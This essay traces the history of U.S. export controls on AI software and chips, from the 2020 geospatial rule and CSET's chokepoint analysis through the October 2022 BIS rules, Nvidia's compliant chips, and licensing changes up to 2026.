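Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) called the Commerce Department's new control the first dual-use export control explicitly aimed at a kind of AI software. Commerce imposed it temporarily under a 2012 procedure, without using section 1758. The firm's lawyers, including Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at Commerce, suspected that officials chose this route so they could act at once, because section 1758 would have required them to publish a proposal first.

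The lawyers also showed how hard it was to define software precisely. "Geospatial" might cover only satellite and aerial images, or also panoramic phone video with location data. Under the deemed-export rule, an engineer on a work visa would need a licence to receive the code, even if he had written it himself.

The broad list made no progress for years. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*, the U.S.-China Commission criticised Commerce for asking for comments and then failing to produce the lists that Congress had ordered. Bureaucracy probably caused some of the delay. But most of the AI entries would also have been hard to justify under the Act's conditions, since other countries were developing the same methods and a control would not have stopped them from spreading.

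### Why chips were a better target

Ben Buchanan of CSET, who later wrote its primer on the inputs to AI, told the Senate Banking Committee in July 2019 that export controls fail if either the legal tool or the technology is a poor fit (*Testimony Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2019). He and his colleagues then considered which of AI's inputs were suited to export controls.

Chips suited export controls much better than algorithms or data did. A leading laboratory needed thousands of chips and had to replace them every few years to keep up, and the few companies that could make the best ones depended on machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Algorithms and data crossed borders too easily. Anyone could copy trained software in minutes, and the same program often had both civilian and military uses.

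Sacks's criteria, which she had not applied in this way, lead to a similar conclusion:

| Criterion | Published AI algorithms | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |
|---|---|---|
| Essential to military technology | Rarely | Doubtful, since many weapons use older chips |
| Few people know how to make it | No | Yes |
| Comes only from countries with similar controls | No | Only the United States and its allies made the best, but most allies had no similar controls |

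Hardware does much better on the second criterion and could meet the third if the allies cooperated. It does not clearly meet the first, and much of the later debate was about whether general-purpose chips had enough military use to justify a ban.

In 2021, Khan used this analysis to recommend export controls on the supply chain's chokepoints, with the first goal of slowing China's construction of chip factories. He also saw a security benefit in China's dependence on imported chips, because other countries could later refuse to sell them. This reasoning supports blocking chipmaking machines first and restricting chips more selectively.

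### From two generations to the largest possible lead

The NSCAI gave similar advice in its final report that March. Silicon UK's *US To Squeeze Chip Choke Points To Thwart China Ambitions* reported that the commissioners wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt "presumptive denial" for advanced chipmaking tools, meaning officials would normally refuse licences to sell them to China. The commissioners also wanted to write into policy a long-standing practice of keeping China's chip industry about two generations behind.

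A two-generation limit would always keep China behind the leading chipmakers but let its chips keep improving. When the leaders were making 5 nm chips, the limit allowed China roughly 10 nm. When they moved to 3 nm, it would allow 7 nm.

On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the old "sliding scale" policy, under which America needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He argued for a tougher approach because such chips were the basis for many other technologies, and because the controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine had shown that export controls could wear down an adversary's army as well as prevent sales. He said Russia was putting chips from dishwashers into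 military equipment.

Sullivan was speaking at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had set up to continue the NSCAI's work, and he opened by recalling a speech he had given to the NSCAI the year before. The commissioners clearly had the administration's attention, but Sullivan went well beyond their advice on chips.

### The rules of 7 October 2022

Commerce had already told the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD by letter to stop selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. The letters became public at the start of September. The full rules followed on 7 October and took effect in stages over two weeks. The table draws on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) and on CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an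 analysis by Gregory Allen.

| Target | What needed a licence |
|---|---|
| AI chips | Chips that could do at least 300 trillion operations a second *and* exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more |
| Chip factories in China | American items for plants making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, working memory at 18 nm or below, or storage chips with at least 128 layers |
| American personnel | Helping such plants to develop or produce chips |
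| Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment | American parts and other items used to build their machines |
| Foreign chipmakers | Making advanced AI or supercomputer chips for Chinese customers with American machines or software |

The last row matters because every advanced chip factory uses American technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with that technology. So TSMC could not make a Chinese company's AI chips without risking its supply of American machines.

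Commerce would normally refuse licences for advanced AI chips and for Chinese-owned factories. It would consider licences for foreign-owned factories in China case by case, which helped South Korean firms with large plants there.

The two conditions for AI chips were meant to cover those that data centres link together to train large models, but not those in games consoles. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It could do 312 trillion operations a second, slightly more than the limit, and exchange exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering China the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second, and so needed no licence.

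The lower data transfer speed might slow a Chinese laboratory's training runs only a little. In a hypothetical run, each step takes six seconds of calculation, after which every chip has to exchange 1,200 gigabytes. The exchange takes two seconds at the higher speed and three at the lower one, so a step lasts nine seconds instead of eight. Engineers can shrink the difference further by sending data while the chips are still calculating.

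The rule on personnel was unusually broad. Earlier controls generally applied only to Americans who knew they were helping with something like a missile. Commerce argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that Chinese efforts to merge civilian and military industry made it hard to know when this was the case. It therefore required a licence even when an engineer could not tell what the chips were for. But it exempted deemed exports from the new requirement for AI chips, so an American chip-design company did not need an extra licence to let a Chinese employee in California work on them.

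### What reasons did the government give?

The Commerce Department cited China's military modernisation and human rights abuses as reasons for the export controls. It said China used advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, improve jamming and signals intelligence, and watch its citizens.

The US government also noted in the rule that China "has announced its intent to become the world leader in AI by 2030", a reference to the 2017 AI plan. American commentators had begun citing the plan as proof of a threat five years earlier, and it was now part of the official justification for a ban. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, repeated the point in the press release.

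Commerce again did not use section 1758, the 2018 Act's special procedure for emerging technologies. That procedure would have required officials to consider foreign availability and the harm to American industry before acting. Officials wrote that the "urgent need" to counter China's actions left no time for the notice and comment period, and they based the rules on the Act's general powers instead.

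### Did fear of China and its weakness in chips produce the rules?

The best evidence that the sceptical assessments influenced the rules is how closely the rules match them. CSET had identified chipmaking equipment as China's greatest weakness, treated 16 nm and below as the state of the art, and recommended controlling the chokepoints. Officials controlled equipment for plants making chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, and the parts Chinese firms would need to build their own equipment.

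This is suggestive, but any competent engineer might have chosen the same threshold, because most chipmakers adopted a new kind of transistor at 16 or 14 nm.

Several of CSET's staff also went to work in the White House. Jason Matheny, its founding director and an NSCAI commissioner, took a senior technology job there in 2021 but left before the October rules. Buchanan and Khan joined too. Tarun Chhabra, another former CSET fellow, was the National Security Council's senior director for technology when he discussed competition with China at Brookings' public event *Global China* (2022), a week before the rules came out. These men could influence policy from inside the government, but their appointments don't prove that CSET's research changed anyone's mind, since administrations tend to hire people who already agree with them.

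Washington was already alarmed about Chinese AI in 2018, but by early 2020 this had led to only one minor software rule, so alarm alone was evidently not enough. By 2022 officials knew in detail how China depended on foreign chipmaking. They had also used that dependence against Huawei, which lost access to TSMC in 2020. Allen wrote that the measures against Huawei had devastated its chip-design arm, and that the October 2022 rules used very similar measures.

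The main American complaint about Huawei, a telecommunications company, was about spying through phone networks, not AI. So the government acquired one of its most important tools for reasons that had little to do with either side of the AI dispute. After Russia invaded Ukraine, a large group of allies showed that they could deny chips to a major economy.

The military motive was also older than the alarm about AI. In 2015, two years before China's AI plan, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese supercomputer centres that it linked to nuclear weapons work. According to Allen, the centre at the National University of Defense Technology kept getting the processors through shell companies. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* describes the same problem with later rules against selling to military buyers, which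 American companies obeyed but Chinese resellers got around by passing the chips on. Someone who cared only about the Chinese military could therefore have concluded that only a ban on the whole country would work.

Military and human rights concerns only partly explain which chips the government restricted. The Chinese military's public orders for AI chips were small, and police can run face recognition on hardware far below the limits. The limits fitted supercomputing and the training of large AI models. Supercomputing connects the limits to nuclear weapons, but Sullivan's demand for the largest possible lead makes more sense if the White House also thought AI would be decisive. Allen concluded that the administration believed "the hype about the transformative potential of AI".

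The controls on AI chips were mostly motivated by fear of China's progress in AI and made possible by its dependence on foreign chips. A decade of worry about weapons laboratories and the experience with Huawei also played a part, and the two camps were less opposed than this account suggests. In 2023 Allen told the U.S.-China Commission, in testimony published as CSIS's *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, that China might quickly take the lead in government and military adoption of AI. He also discussed using its dependence on foreign chips to influence its AI industry. A person could believe both, and the policy made most sense to people who did, because there was little reason to accept the drawbacks of a ban unless China was a credible competitor that could not make its own chips.

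### Chip subsidies and foreign researchers

Competition with China also helped produce the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. The NSCAI had asked for $35 billion in federal support for chip research and manufacturing, and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *AI Commission Calls for Federal Investments in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Research* (2021) welcomed the request. Congress provided about $52 billion, on the condition that companies taking the money not make certain investments in China.

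The commission can claim less credit for the chip subsidies than the figures suggest. Congress had authorised them in a defence bill two months before the commission's final report, and had many other reasons to pay for them. In one speech, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, called semiconductors "ground-zero" in the technological competition with China, but she also spoke about her father's lost factory job and how COVID had exposed American dependence on foreign suppliers. The association that welcomed the commission's request represents the companies that stood to receive the money.

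The two camps had largely agreed on talent. Schmidt, the NSCAI and Toner all wanted the United States to admit more foreign scientists, and Sullivan called the country's appeal to them an advantage that was "ours to lose". The administration made it easier for people with advanced degrees in critical fields to apply for permanent residence without an employer's sponsorship. The change was useful but modest, because only Congress can raise the number of green cards and it did not do so.

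In 2020 President Trump barred some Chinese graduate students with links to institutions that supported the Chinese military, and President Biden kept the ban. Fear of China helped proposals to restrict Chinese technology and subsidise American factories much more than it helped proposals to admit foreign scientists, many of whom would have been Chinese. This was odd, because American AI research depended heavily on such scientists.

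### Did the controls work?

Allen described the October rules as four connected chokeholds. China could not buy the best AI chips, have its own advanced designs manufactured abroad, buy the machines to make them at home, or import the parts to build such machines. He wrote that the government was "strangling with an intent to kill", and on the whole he approved. (Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, paid for the report.)

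Allen answered the most common objection, that the ban would help China in the long run. Nvidia had about 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, according to an estimate he cited, partly because programmers relied on its software, CUDA. Chinese chip designers could not win the customers they needed to fund improvements, and a ban on Nvidia would give them those customers. Allen thought this reasoning was sound for a ban on chips alone, but he thought the other three chokeholds would stop Chinese designers from getting competitive chips made. CSIS later noted that Biren's and Cambricon's designs had been perhaps only a year behind Nvidia's in quality before the rules cut the two companies off.

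Allen's prediction about manufacturing held up less well. He wrote that the U.S. government was trying to put SMIC's 14 nm production line out of business. Less than a year later, Huawei was selling phones with 7 nm chips made by SMIC. One likely reason, which Allen had mentioned, was that Chinese firms had been buying foreign equipment far faster than they needed it. The United States had also acted before its main allies. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) asked whether it had been wise to move alone rather than take more time to bring them in. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of some of their own machines in 2023, but Chinese factories kept those they had already bought.

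By 2025 and 2026 there was good evidence on both sides. The controls seemed to limit Chinese companies' computing power. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July 2026 because it lacked computing power, and leading Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia chips despite official pressure to buy domestic ones. Toner, who had argued against broad controls in 2019, told lawmakers in May 2025 that access to advanced chips was America's "biggest advantage" over China in AI. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025) reported that she called the chip controls a huge success, though "imperfectly applied and imperfectly enforced". Her position had changed little, because her earlier objection had been to restrictions on research and open technology.

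The self-reliance argument also gained support. Chinese firms were supplying a growing share of the country's etching and deposition machines, and Huawei was expected to make millions of AI chips. But China's self-reliance policy predated the October rules. China had been subsidising its chip industry since 2014 and had redoubled its efforts after the American ban on ZTE in 2018. The rules did give Chinese buyers a much stronger reason to support local suppliers than subsidies alone had.

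The success of Chinese models is weaker evidence against the controls than it appears. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip with slower connections that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits. DeepSeek's engineers were very good at saving computing power, but the rules had allowed China to buy the hardware they used. R1 is therefore better evidence of where Commerce had set the limits than of what a full ban would have done.

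The controls largely failed if the aim was to deny American chips to the Chinese military, since military buyers kept finding intermediaries, and they also failed if it was to stop China from building good AI models. They did better at keeping the best chips scarce and expensive in China. This most likely set Chinese developers back by some months and reduced the number of customers they could serve, but nobody can measure the effect without knowing what they would have done with unlimited chips.

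### Chip policy after 2022

Commerce tightened the rules a year later, announcing changes on 17 October 2023 that took effect that November. The changes, described in Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), dropped the test of connection speed, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia responded with a weaker chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025, then let them resume that summer.

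In December 2025 the government went much further and authorised sales of the H200. That chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second, more than three times the limit set in 2022, and its connections are 50% faster than the old limit allowed. Allen had expected officials to hold the limits constant so that China fell further behind every year as the rest of the world advanced. Instead, they let China buy more powerful chips as Nvidia's best chips improved.

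This is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. Its supporters used a version of the self-reliance argument, saying that Chinese developers who could buy good American chips would stay dependent on them and leave Huawei with fewer customers. Opponents replied that China lacked computing power more than anything else. David Feith, the former State Department official, still defended strict controls before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. Feith (2026) argued in *AI and the American Dream* that they were important to preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages.

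The limits on chipmaking machines proved more durable than those on chips. In 2026, Washington was again licensing powerful processors for China, but Chinese factories still could not buy the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make the best chips. Khan had pointed to roughly this combination in 2021, with China free to buy many good chips but unable to make them.
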